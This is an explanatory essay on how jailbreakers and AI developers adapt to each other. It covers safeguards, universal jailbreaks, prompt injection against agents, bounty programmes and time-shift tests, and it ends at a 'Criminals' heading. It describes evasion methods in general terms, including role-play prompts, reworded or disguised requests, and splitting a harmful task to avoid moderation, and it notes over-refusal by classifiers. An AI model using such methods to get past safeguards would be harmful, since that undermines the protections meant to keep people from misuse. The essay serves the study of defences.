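# Jailbreaks and safeguard patches as an autocurriculum: how users and AI developers adapt to each other

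## What are jailbreaks, safeguards and patches?

A jailbreak is a way to get an AI model to give help that its safeguards are meant to prevent. The models discussed here are large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text to produce text. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic offer them as chat assistants (ChatGPT and Claude) and, increasingly, as agents that browse the web and operate software. Some of what these models can do would be dangerous if misused, such as helping someone write malware or grow a pathogen, so developers add safeguards. Some users look for ways past the safeguards, and developers respond to known attacks with patches, which are changes to a safeguard or to the model. Users then look for ways past the patched system.

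Users and AI developers have been adapting to each other in public since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. This looks much like what machine-learning researchers call an autocurriculum, a sequence of new problems that learners create for one another as they adapt. Whether the resemblance goes deeper depends on details such as what a safeguard consists of and how quickly a developer can change it.

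### How a chat model comes to refuse

A chat model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large and mixed collection of writing. Developers then train it to follow instructions and add refusal training, which teaches it to decline certain requests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, lists three common methods in its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025). The first is fine-tuning, or further training, on examples of refusals. The second is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. The third is constitutional AI, in which a written set of principles replaces much of the human judgment. The Forum left open whether any of these methods can be made reliably robust.

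A model can respond safely to a risky request without refusing outright. With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI moved to what it calls safe-completion, which trains the model to give the most helpful answer it safely can. OpenAI said the change made the model safer and improved its answers, but SC Media reported that at least three groups of researchers claimed to have jailbroken GPT-5 within a day of its release.

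### What developers put around the model

Other safeguards sit outside the model, in the service through which people reach it, and developers can change them without retraining the model.

The main safeguard is the classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that checks what users send and what the model writes, and flags or blocks whatever looks harmful. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company runs several at once, each for a different kind of harm. When a classifier flags something, the service can stop the answer or add instructions that guide the model toward a safer one. It can also hand the request to a weaker model, as happens when a user asks Claude Fable 5 about virology, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Classifiers miss some harmful content and flag some harmless content. To catch more harmful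 requests, developers can set them to flag some that are probably harmless, so that a request has to look clearly safe to get through. This leads to over-refusal, the blocking of harmless requests.

A real-time classifier has to be fast and use little compute. Later review of logs can be slower and use more, so developers can run stronger classifiers and look for patterns that appear only across multiple conversations. Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and then examines the summaries account by account.

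Review can lead to warnings and account bans. These matter because finding a new jailbreak usually takes many failed attempts, and each failure may raise a flag. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes months of testing by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. By the end, its testers could still find attacks that got past OpenAI's whole system for blocking biological misuse, but only by using sophisticated techniques and raising a large number of flags. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers, and an ordinary user would probably have been banned before finding such an attack.

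Finally, developers give different users different levels of access. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms: Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for general use, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small number of trusted partners. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's programme for cybersecurity professionals requires identity checks, monitoring and agreed limits on use.

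The cycle of attack and patch depends on the developer hosting the model. An open-weight model's weights (the numbers learned in training) are public, so anyone can download the model and run it privately. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, users can then easily remove its refusals and switch off any classifiers, and the developer cannot patch copies it no longer controls.

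### One-off jailbreaks, universal jailbreaks and prompt injection

Much of the public argument about how easy jailbreaking is arises because people mean different things by "jailbreak". A screenshot of a chatbot saying something vile shows a one-off jailbreak. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the UK institute's testing team, contrasted this with a universal jailbreak, a reusable method that keeps producing accurate, harmful answers through the many exchanges a dangerous project would need.

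Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because they expect serious misuse to require many answers. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, assumes that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that works on only one question would be little help. Anthropic was not certain of this, since a person might get a usable plan from a short exchange and carry it out without further help.

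Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) classifies jailbreaks by how much they unlock. Minor jailbreaks only reach requests that a classifier was blocking as a precaution, narrow harmful ones unlock one specific dangerous behaviour, and universal ones unlock a whole class. The UK institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by the time of its trends report, which covers models released up to October 2025. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a more recent universal jailbreak that got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, to help with cyberattacks.

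Prompt injection is a different problem from jailbreaking, though the two often occur together. An injection is text that makes a model follow instructions from a source with no authority to give them, such as a web page it reads. The user is often the victim of an injection, rather than the person seeking forbidden help, as in a jailbreak. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two conventional software flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. The flaws looked harmless until CAISI combined them with an injection attack. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites they had logged in to.

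### Once round the cycle

The launch of Fable 5 is a good example, although few jailbreaks cause this much disruption. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt it past its cybersecurity safeguards, and it identified software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. The finding went into a report rather than onto a forum, but the US government learned of it and imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic then reproduced the results and trained a new classifier. By 30 June it reported that the classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Access returned the next day. In the same announcement, Anthropic invited security researchers to submit further jailbreaks of Fable 5, so the next search would target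 the patched system.

Anthropic, which has a stake in the question, maintained that the technique had exposed nothing dangerous because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The sequence of steps is the same whether or not Anthropic was right.

Jailbreaks may be discovered by hobbyists, criminals, government testers, people seeking a bounty or contest prize, or the developer's own automated searches. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks before releasing GPT-5.6. A finder may then post the method, sell it, keep it or report it privately. If nobody reports the jailbreak, the developer has to detect it by reviewing logs or monitoring public forums and black markets. Anthropic pays firms to do this monitoring.

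How long the patch takes depends on what has to change.

| Patch | Reported time |
|---|---|
| Fixing the flaws in ChatGPT Agent | Within one business day (OpenAI) |
| Retraining a classifier on variations of a reported jailbreak | 30–40 minutes to build, 1–2 hours to evaluate, sometimes days more to deploy (Anthropic) |
| Adjusting classifiers without major changes to the system | Often 1–10 days (Anthropic) |
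| Rewriting a classifier's rules in detail and retraining it | Several weeks, for Fable 5's biology classifier (Anthropic) |
| Developing a new kind of defence | Weeks to months (Anthropic) |

Changes to refusal training take the longest to reach users because the developer has to release a new version of the model. Anthropic acknowledged in a 2026 proposal for grading the severity of jailbreaks that some will take a long time to patch by any method, because they exploit such basic abilities of the model.

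In 2025 Anthropic expected that, for the models its weapons classifiers protect, a highly effective and publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on 10 to 20% of days, or fewer. This forecast depends on the company noticing each jailbreak soon after it appears, and having fast patches ready doesn't help against a jailbreak that its finder keeps secret.

### The forum years

The first public rounds of this contest, between 2022 and 2024, were much less sophisticated. Most of the dedicated classifiers described above came later, and methods from that time are a poor guide to what works on a current model. But these early rounds are unusually well documented, because users did so much of their searching for jailbreaks on open forums.

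The best-known early jailbreak prompts asked ChatGPT to play a character who was free of its rules. Users posted them on Reddit and Discord, discussed whether they still worked, and revised them. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023, and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts. Nearly four-fifths of these accounts shared a jailbreak only once, while 28 continued for more than 100 days.

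Many of the prompts were variants of one another. The researchers grouped them by similar wording into 131 clusters, which they called communities. Nine in ten clusters had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small clusters circulated for 42 days and involved two accounts, while the few large ones lasted 208 days and involved 24 accounts. One highly effective prompt stayed online for more than 240 days.

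The oldest large cluster, which used simple role-play, appeared on Reddit in January 2023 and stopped spreading after October, perhaps because OpenAI kept patching against it. Prompts in a later cluster combined several techniques and were about twice as long. Across the whole collection, prompts were longest in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI updated ChatGPT. The timing suggests that users were adapting to patches. It is weaker evidence that their attacks were improving, because Shen and colleagues found no significant relation between a prompt's length and its success.

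They also tested 55 prompts from the large clusters on three dated versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT. The attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model answered a forbidden question, was 0.69 on the March 2023 version, 0.67 on June's and 0.10 on November's. The similar rates in March and June do not prove that OpenAI's early patches failed, because users wrote some of these prompts after June, while using the newer version. Without any jailbreak, the model answered about 41% of the questions in all three versions (many concerned matters such as political lobbying, on which it seldom refused), so the patch behind the November drop had acted on the prompts rather than the topics. The November version even refused to do simple sums when the request was placed inside one of the old prompts.

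Users can sometimes get past a safeguard that reacts to familiar wording by rewording their prompts. When the researchers paraphrased the prompts or changed a few words, average success rose again to between 0.27 and 0.39, typically in fewer than ten attempts.

### Why safety training leaves gaps

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two general causes, and later researchers still lean on them.

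They called one cause competing objectives. Training rewards a model for continuing text plausibly, following instructions and staying safe, and these goals usually agree. A jailbreak can set them against each other, so that refusing would mean breaking an instruction or producing very unlikely text. The other cause is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers a far wider range of material than safety training, so the model has abilities it was never trained to use safely. It may answer a request written in a form that it understands but its safety training never included, even though it would refuse the same request in plain English.

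To test the idea, Wei and colleagues built attacks on each principle and tried them on leading models of the time, including GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 answered disallowed requests 82% less often than its predecessor, and Claude had apparently been trained against harmful role-play. Every role-play attack on Claude failed, but for each of the 32 harmful requests in the main test set, at least one other attack succeeded. The researchers counted any on-topic answer as a success, accurate or not, so the result shows how easily the attacks got past refusals but doesn't measure how useful the answers would have been to a criminal.

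The two causes remain a hypothesis. Wei and colleagues could not inspect how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the reasons for these failures as insufficiently understood. If the hypothesis is right, the two causes need different patches. More safety examples can fill a gap in coverage, but they do much less about competing objectives, because that problem comes from what training rewards. A larger model does not close the gaps by itself either. GPT-3.5 Turbo was safe from some disguised requests only because it could not read them. GPT-4 could read them, and it answered some that it would have refused in plain English.

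## What would make the cycle an autocurriculum?

Leibo, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the term "autocurriculum" in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019). A learning system stops improving once it has mastered its environment, and building new environments by hand takes a lot of work, so they looked to competition as a source of new challenges. In their example, a player alone at a 19-by-19 board places black stones to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and after finding it the player has nothing left to learn. If a second player adds white stones, the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for millennia.

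Leibo and colleagues call each new problem in an autocurriculum a challenge, and define it as a change in how well one strategy works compared with others. When an opponent finds a counter, the old strategy becomes less effective, and a learner that keeps doing whatever works best will switch to a new one. The learner can be an individual, a species or a whole society. A forum could therefore count as a learner even if most of its members post one jailbreak and leave.

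An autocurriculum can also repeat itself without making progress. In rock-paper-scissors, if most of a population plays rock, players do better by switching to paper. Once paper is common, they do better with scissors, and then with rock again. Each shift is a real challenge, but the same three strategies keep returning. Users and developers could be in this kind of autocurriculum, with neither side gaining anything lasting. The more interesting possibility is escalation, in which the challenges keep changing and each side accumulates new abilities.

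### Hide-and-seek

The best-known demonstration of an accumulating autocurriculum is a game of hide-and-seek. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. The agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. The seekers had to stay still for the first 40% of each game. After that, hiders scored +1 at each step if all of them were hidden and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and seekers scored the opposite. Agents got no reward for touching a box or a ramp. They trained by playing against each other.

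At first the seekers learned to chase and the hiders learned to run. After about 25 million games, the hiders began pushing boxes together and locking them into forts, which made chasing useless. About 75 million games later, the seekers learned to move a ramp up to a fort and jump in. After another 10 million games, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there while the seekers were still frozen.

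The researchers had expected the contest to end here, but a quirk in the simulation let it continue. An agent standing on a box could grab it and still move, taking the box with it. After about 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb from the ramp onto the box and ride it to the fort. The hiders responded by locking every box before building.

Each of these strategies was worth learning only because of an earlier one. Ramps were useless to the seekers until the hiders built forts. But the sequence also depended on the game's setup. Baker and colleagues saw four stages instead of six when they removed the walls, and only two when a single hider faced a single seeker. They thought the game probably wouldn't produce any new strategies after the sixth.

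The score was a poor guide to any of this. A flat score can mean that both sides are improving at the same rate or that neither is improving. The hiders' reward kept falling after they had learned to lock the boxes, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock them all. Not every ability accumulated, either. Agents from later stages were better at remembering the way back to a starting point, but agents from the first stage were the best at counting hidden objects.

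### Improving and going in circles

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, worked out mathematically when competition leads to general improvement. Let φ(v, w) measure how well agent v does against agent w, with positive numbers for wins and negative numbers for losses, so that φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v). A game is transitive if every agent has a rating f and the result depends only on the difference:

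φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

In a transitive game, an agent that beats the current champion also does better than the champion against everyone else. A game is cyclic if each agent's results average out to zero across all possible opponents, so a win against one means a loss against another. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every game of the type they studied is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Few games are purely one or the other, so it is more useful to ask how much of each a contest contains than which type it is.

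Self-play against the latest opponent works well when the transitive part of the game dominates. Otherwise, an agent can improve against one opponent while getting worse against another, so training can cycle without overall improvement. In two games with strong cycles, Balduzzi and colleagues found that ordinary self-play did worse than methods that trained against a collection of earlier agents.

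They caution that someone who has seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper is simply better. In the same way, a jailbreak that looks obsolete may belong to a cycle that nobody has yet seen in full. They also caution that their theorem applies only to symmetric games, in which both players choose from the same set of strategies. Jailbreakers and developers choose from different sets, so the proof does not cover the contest between them, although dividing it into transitive and cyclic parts is still a helpful way to describe it.

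### The time-shift test

Biologists face the same problem with bacteria and phages, the viruses that infect them. Bacteria evolve resistance, and phages evolve ways to overcome it. As *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere* explains, the rate at which phages infect bacteria from the same date may hardly change over time, because each side's adaptation offsets the other's. Researchers therefore use time-shift tests, in which they freeze samples from different dates, then thaw them and test phages from one date on bacteria from earlier and later dates.

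The same test would work for jailbreaks. Let A(i, j) be the share of attempts that succeed when attacks from period i are used against models from period j. The numbers in these two tables are invented.

**Escalation**

| | Models, period 1 | Models, period 2 | Models, period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks, period 1 | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Attacks, period 2 | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| Attacks, period 3 | 90% | 70% | 50% |

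**Cycling**

| | Models, period 1 | Models, period 2 | Models, period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks, period 1 | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| Attacks, period 2 | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| Attacks, period 3 | 30% | 70% | 50% |

In both tables, attacks succeed half the time against models from the same period, so testing only current attacks on current models would show no change in either case.

In the first table, the success rate rises by 20 percentage points with each step down a column, because later attacks work better on every model. It falls by 20 points with each step along a row, because later models resist every attack better. The table follows the formula A(i, j) = 50 + 20(i − j), so the result depends only on a difference in ratings, as in a transitive game.

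In the second table, the success rate of the attacks from period 1 drops from 50% to 30% when the developer patches against them. It then rises to 70% in period 3, because the developer gave up the old defence while dealing with the attacks from period 2. Every row and column averages 50%, so neither side has made general progress.

The tables differ in only two of their nine cells, the corners where the periods are furthest apart: old attacks on new models (10% or 70%) and new attacks on old models (90% or 30%). Comparing only neighbouring periods therefore could not distinguish escalation from cycling. *Host–parasite coevolution and patterns of adaptation across time and space* (Gandon, Buckling and colleagues, 2008) made this point about biological time-shift tests. Its model of cycling also shows how the choice of dates can mislead. If the gap between samples equals one full cycle, the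 parasites do exactly as well as they do against hosts of their own time, so the test misses the cycle. Pooling samples over a long window makes the cycle look smaller than it is.

Biologists call the two patterns arms-race dynamics and fluctuating selection dynamics, and have found both. In one laboratory experiment that Gandon and colleagues discuss, later phages infected a given population of bacteria more often than earlier phages did. Another group revived water fleas and their bacterial parasites from about 30 years of pond sediment. The parasites infected water fleas of their own time better than earlier or later ones. Similarly, antibodies taken from a hepatitis C patient in 1991 could neutralise the patient's virus strain from 1990 but not the original strain from 1977.

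Results from real contests are rarely as clear as those in the invented tables. *Evidence for parasite-mediated selection during short-lasting toxic algal blooms* used a statistical model with separate effects for the parasite's date, the host's date and the gap between them. For jailbreaks, these would correspond to attacks getting stronger overall, models getting harder to attack overall, and attacks working especially well or badly against models from a particular time.

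An arms race can also turn into cycling. *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes* (Koskella and Brockhurst, 2014) describes a much-studied pairing in which bacteria and phages escalated for the first 200 to 250 bacterial generations. By then, broad resistance and broad infectivity reduced fitness, and the two populations began to oscillate instead.

Other contests stop early, as in the first experiments with *E. coli* and phage, which usually lasted about one round before the bacteria evolved resistance that the phage could not overcome. One proposed reason is that bacteria have many ways to change or lose the molecule a phage attaches to, while the phage has to evolve a specific fit to the new version. With jailbreaks, the attacker may have the advantage, because they need only one way of making a request that the developer failed to cover.

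*CRISPR-Cas immunity leads to a coevolutionary arms race* (Common, Morley and colleagues, 2019) describes bacteria with a defence that resembles a classifier retrained on reported jailbreaks. The bacteria store short pieces of phage DNA and use them to recognise the same phage later. A phage can escape by mutating the matching piece of its DNA, much as users got past early patches by rewording their prompts. Common and colleagues tested samples from days 1, 4 and 9 against one another in eight populations. The share of bacteria that an average phage could infect rose from 29% to 57% and then levelled off at 53%. The share of phages that an average bacterium could resist rose from 1% to 67% and then to 99%. This arms race ended quickly in most populations. By day 16 the phages had died out in 44 of the experiment's 48 populations, including 11 in which the bacteria had died out too.

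### How users and developers differ

In hide-and-seek, two teams compete over one score, but people looking for jailbreaks want different things, such as a crude story, a bounty payment or working malware, and a patch that stops one of them may not affect the others. The mix of attacks collected can therefore change from one period to the next without anyone getting better at attacking. If professional testers supplied a larger share of the attacks in period 3 than in period 1, attack success would rise down each column of the table, as it does under escalation.

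It is also unclear how well ideas from two-sided games apply to so many attackers. *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution* (Raj and Deb, 2026) proposes evolving a population of jailbreaks and a population of safeguards against each other, scoring every jailbreak against every safeguard. It leaves open whether this would still work with many groups of attackers and defenders adapting on different schedules.

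Developers update in steps, so attackers work against an unchanged system until the next patch or model. A new model usually differs from the old one in more than its safeguards. Its new abilities can make it easier or harder to jailbreak for reasons unrelated to any earlier attack, whereas the boxes and ramps in hide-and-seek behaved the same way throughout training. But new abilities may also keep creating new weaknesses, so the contest need not run out of strategies as hide-and-seek did.

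New abilities also complicate the time-shift test. A new attack may fail on an old model because the model cannot follow it, as with GPT-3.5 Turbo and disguised requests. The low success rate in that corner of the table would look like a sign of cycling.

Old jailbreaks stay public, which could help prevent cycling. Leibo and colleagues point out that when a learner forgets how to beat an old strategy, that strategy can return. Successful self-play systems therefore usually train against a large and varied set of past opponents. Leibo and colleagues also suggest that long cultural memory has allowed humans to escape such cycles and build one innovation on another. Forums and research papers provide this memory for both users and developers. A developer can test a new model against thousands of known jailbreaks before releasing it. If it doesn't, users can try them on release day.

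Old models are harder to keep. Biologists can freeze samples, and researchers who train attacker and defender models against each other can save every version. But developers retire commercial models and change the classifiers around them without releasing the old ones. Outsiders can easily try old attacks on new models, but they often cannot try new attacks on old models with their original safeguards, so cycling is easier to detect than escalation is to demonstrate. For example, the test of forum jailbreaks on three versions of GPT-3.5 fills in little more than one row of the table. The attacks succeeded less often on the last version, but a patch would have that effect at first whether the pattern was cycling or escalation.

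The developer also has to keep the model useful. A safeguard that blocked every request would reduce every entry in the table to zero, but it would leave the developer with nothing to sell. Raj and Deb would therefore score safeguards on both how many attacks they stop and how often they refuse harmless requests. They would also score jailbreaks on how hard they are to detect, which matters when failed attempts can get an account banned.

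The drawbacks of a defence can determine which pattern appears. *Spatial Structure Mitigates Fitness Costs in Host-Parasite Coevolution* (Ashby, Gupta and Buckling, 2014) reports simulations in which well-mixed populations of bacteria and phages were much less likely to evolve broad resistance and infectivity when these traits greatly reduced fitness. Over-refusal is a comparable drawback for a developer. If complaints about it lead the developer to relax a defence against attacks that nobody has used for a while, those attacks may start working again.

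### What the evidence has to show

The cycle is an autocurriculum only if each side responds to the other. Two sides that improved independently could also produce the escalation table. Good evidence that attackers respond to patches would be attacks that avoid exactly what a patch blocks, or a difference between attackers who faced the patch and attackers who did not. There should also be evidence that developers changed their safeguards because of particular attacks.

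Showing escalation takes more:

1. Later attacks have to beat old models more often than the attacks of the time did, so that A(3, 1) is greater than A(1, 1). The old models have to be capable enough to follow the attacks.
2. Later attacks also have to beat new models more often than old attacks do, so that A(3, 3) is greater than A(1, 3). If the old attacks work better, they have regained their force, which points to cycling.
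3. Some of the later attacks have to exploit new weaknesses. Rewording a blocked prompt may get past a patch, but it is closer to running a little faster than to discovering the ramp.
4. The periods have to be far enough apart for old defences to lapse, and the samples narrow enough in time for a cycle to remain visible.
5. The comparison has to use the same harmful tasks, the same standard of success and similar attackers with a similar number of attempts. It also has to report over-refusal for each model, since a developer can lower every success rate by blocking more harmless requests.

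## Who looks for jailbreaks, and what are they rewarded for finding?

People look for jailbreaks to gain attention, prize money, a salary or the proceeds of crime. Their motives affect what they search for and whether the developer hears about what they find. Until the developer learns of a jailbreak, it has nothing to patch, and other attackers have no new defence to respond to.

### Hobbyists

Hobbyists mostly get attention, and they get it when other people can see that their jailbreak worked. This gives them a reason to post it quickly, so the developer learns of it when everyone else does. One of the best known hobbyists is called Pliny the Liberator. In June 2026, SecurityWeek reported Pliny's claim to have "liberated" Claude Fable 5 shortly after its release. At the end of that month, Anthropic said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak of the model and that all the reported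 jailbreaks were minor.

Outsiders have trouble settling such disputes because a screenshot rarely shows that a jailbreak works more than once. Jailbreakers therefore get more publicity for striking answers than for reliable methods.

0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11* (2026) attributes the US government's export controls on Fable 5 to Pliny's jailbreak, but Anthropic attributes them to the report by Amazon researchers. Anthropic was in a better position to know, because it spent the following weeks working through that report with the government. 0DIN runs a bounty programme for jailbreaks and sells a tool for testing models against them.

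### Bounties for universal jailbreaks

Software companies have long paid outsiders "bug bounties" for reporting security flaws, partly to give the finders a reason not to exploit them. According to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers as late as August 2024. That month Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas such as chemical and biological weapons. It worked with HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for others, and gave participants access to safeguards it had not yet deployed.

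Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes the first test of its weapons classifiers. Participants could use any technique to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by a prototype of the classifiers, to answer ten forbidden questions. A jailbreak counted as universal only if the model answered all ten in detail. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* reported that none found a universal jailbreak. If one person had won $15,000, the prize would have been about $5 per hour of the group's work, so most participants probably had other reasons for taking part.

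In February 2025 Anthropic set a different challenge, with eight levels to pass on a demonstration version of the same model. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* counts 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats. Four teams passed every level and shared $55,000. One used a universal jailbreak, another used what HackerOne called a borderline-universal one, and the other two combined several jailbreaks. The number of participants, the format and the version of the system had all changed since the first test, so these results are not good evidence that attackers had improved.

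Anthropic raised the top reward to $25,000 in May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), invited researchers tested an updated version of the classifiers, not yet deployed, on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and only verified universal jailbreaks qualified. Finding flaws at this stage lets a developer fix them before ordinary users see the system. When that round ended, the participants moved on to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people had seen on public forums, even if someone else had discovered them, as long as the jailbreaks drew out information about biological threats.

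OpenAI's biology bounties have similar aims, but their terms have changed from round to round. The first of the four rewards in the table was for ChatGPT agent (OpenAI, 2025). The next two come from OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026). In July 2026, OpenAI made the bounty a continuing private programme (OpenAI, 2026).

| Applications opened | Model | Task for the top reward | Top reward | Named second prize |
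|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | One prompt that gets answers to ten questions | $25,000 | $10,000 for answering all ten with several prompts |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | The same, without triggering moderation | $25,000 | $10,000, on the same terms |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | One prompt for five questions, without triggering moderation | $25,000 | None |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.5 until 27 July | A universal jailbreak that defeats OpenAI's biosafety challenge | $50,000 | None |

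These rules encourage people to look for the kind of jailbreak OpenAI has most reason to fear, a single prompt that anyone could copy and reuse. From August 2025 the prompt also had to avoid triggering OpenAI's moderation, so participants had to look for methods that were harder to detect. The rules give them much less reason to work out a separate method for each question. By April 2026 OpenAI no longer offered the $10,000 prize for doing so, although it could still make smaller awards for partial success. But a patient criminal could use several methods as easily as one, or divide a harmful task among several AI agents so that no single request reveals it.

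Participants in the GPT-5.5 bounty had to keep their prompts, the model's answers and all their findings confidential. OpenAI therefore learns of a successful jailbreak well before other attackers do, if others learn of it at all. But outsiders cannot tell how many people tried, how close they came or what OpenAI patched in response unless OpenAI publishes that information.

How a bounty defines a jailbreak also affects how secure a model appears. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* gives results from Fable 5's system card, the report Anthropic published with the model. A public bounty drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours, a rate that suggests software generated many of them. It produced no universal jailbreaks and two that worked on specific tasks, which Anthropic described as "simpler, more dual-use". A private bounty with 2,000 submissions produced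 none of either kind. Yet at least 11 jailbreaks that 0DIN already knew about worked on Fable 5. The two results are compatible because a jailbreak can work without being universal.

Anthropic later invited people to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne. This programme is broader and covers any potential cybersecurity jailbreak. Anthropic was also setting up a team to monitor its main channels for such reports around the clock. Its description of the programme gave no reward amounts, so the effect on what people look for is hard to predict.

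### Software bugs pay more

Jailbreak bounties differ from ordinary software bug bounties, which pay for flaws in a company's code and infrastructure. Such a flaw might expose other customers' data, for example, without getting the model to say anything forbidden. Anthropic also runs a software bug bounty through HackerOne. In the May 2026 version of its rules, Anthropic excluded jailbreaks and asked people to report them by email instead.

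OpenAI's largest advertised reward is for software flaws. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can earn a base payment of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. Bonuses can bring the total to $172,000, more than three times the top reward in the biology programme. Someone able to find both kinds of flaw might reasonably spend their time on software, where a report can also earn extra for a reliable demonstration of the bug.

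### Contests and the move to agents

Contests attract a wider range of people. Gray Swan, a security startup in Pittsburgh, has run the Arena, an online contest platform, since September 2024. Entrants win money for red teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find weaknesses. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes how the work has changed, drawing on an interview with the company's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson.

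In the first contest, entrants tried to make chatbots break their rules. Fredrikson recalled that entrants often jailbroke open models from Chinese laboratories within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but skilled entrants could usually jailbreak them within about a day. The most successful entrant on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne.

Gray Swan relaunched the Arena in October 2026 with its largest contest so far, which offered $300,000 for prompt injections against agents. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the prizes, and Gray Swan released new scenarios each week until 2 November. The prize money therefore drew people away from jailbreaks and towards prompt injection, which had become a more pressing problem for the sponsors as they sold more agents.

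Attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. Fredrikson said that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the leading models, although Gray Swan has worked hard to keep the Arena's community at around 15,000. The company has added beginners' challenges, training certificates and a route for top performers to be invited to professional testing work. If less skilled entrants drop out anyway, the change in who is attacking could be mistaken for escalation between attackers and developers. Comparing an early chatbot contest with a recent agent contest could give the same impression.

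Gray Swan also runs private contests for AI companies, sometimes on models without their usual safeguards. Vetted participants sign nondisclosure agreements. A private contest can test more dangerous abilities, but the public learns less from it. Fredrikson said developers have made their models much more robust since 2024. Contests may have contributed, but he did not link particular finds to patches.

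### Government testers and developers' own teams

Government testers do not depend on prizes, so they can spend weeks on a system that a bounty hunter would give up on. They can also report their findings privately to the developer. The UK AI Security Institute works with Anthropic and OpenAI under voluntary arrangements. In February 2026 it announced an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. It has also worked with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on adapting the software industry's disclosure practices to AI safeguards.

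Under those practices, the finder usually tells the company first and publishes once a fix is available. This fits jailbreaks imperfectly. A software company can often repair the faulty code, but a jailbreak may exploit an ability that the model needs for ordinary work. Publishing after a patch could then help attackers find a variation that still works. Anthropic's draft severity scale treats a jailbreak as harder to discover if a trusted finder has kept it confidential.

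Reports from government testers have led to patches, including for flaws that CAISI, the US testing body, found in ChatGPT Agent. CAISI also tested Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5 before and after the patch that followed the Amazon report, a comparison few outsiders get to make. Anthropic has promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards it builds in response, so that government testers can check them independently.

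Developers' own teams have the most direct route from finding a jailbreak to patching it. Anthropic wants its staff and partners to find major jailbreaks before malicious users do. In the month before Fable 5's launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's safeguards by moving people from other teams. One of its outside contractors, 10a Labs, also spent 20 hours trying unsuccessfully to create ransomware with Claude Opus 4.8 running behind Fable 5's safeguards.

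Private testing can make it hard to tell from public evidence how jailbreaks and safeguards have adapted to each other. If a developer finds and fixes a weakness before release, the attack and the patch both happen inside the company, and users see only a model on which the attack fails.

### Criminals

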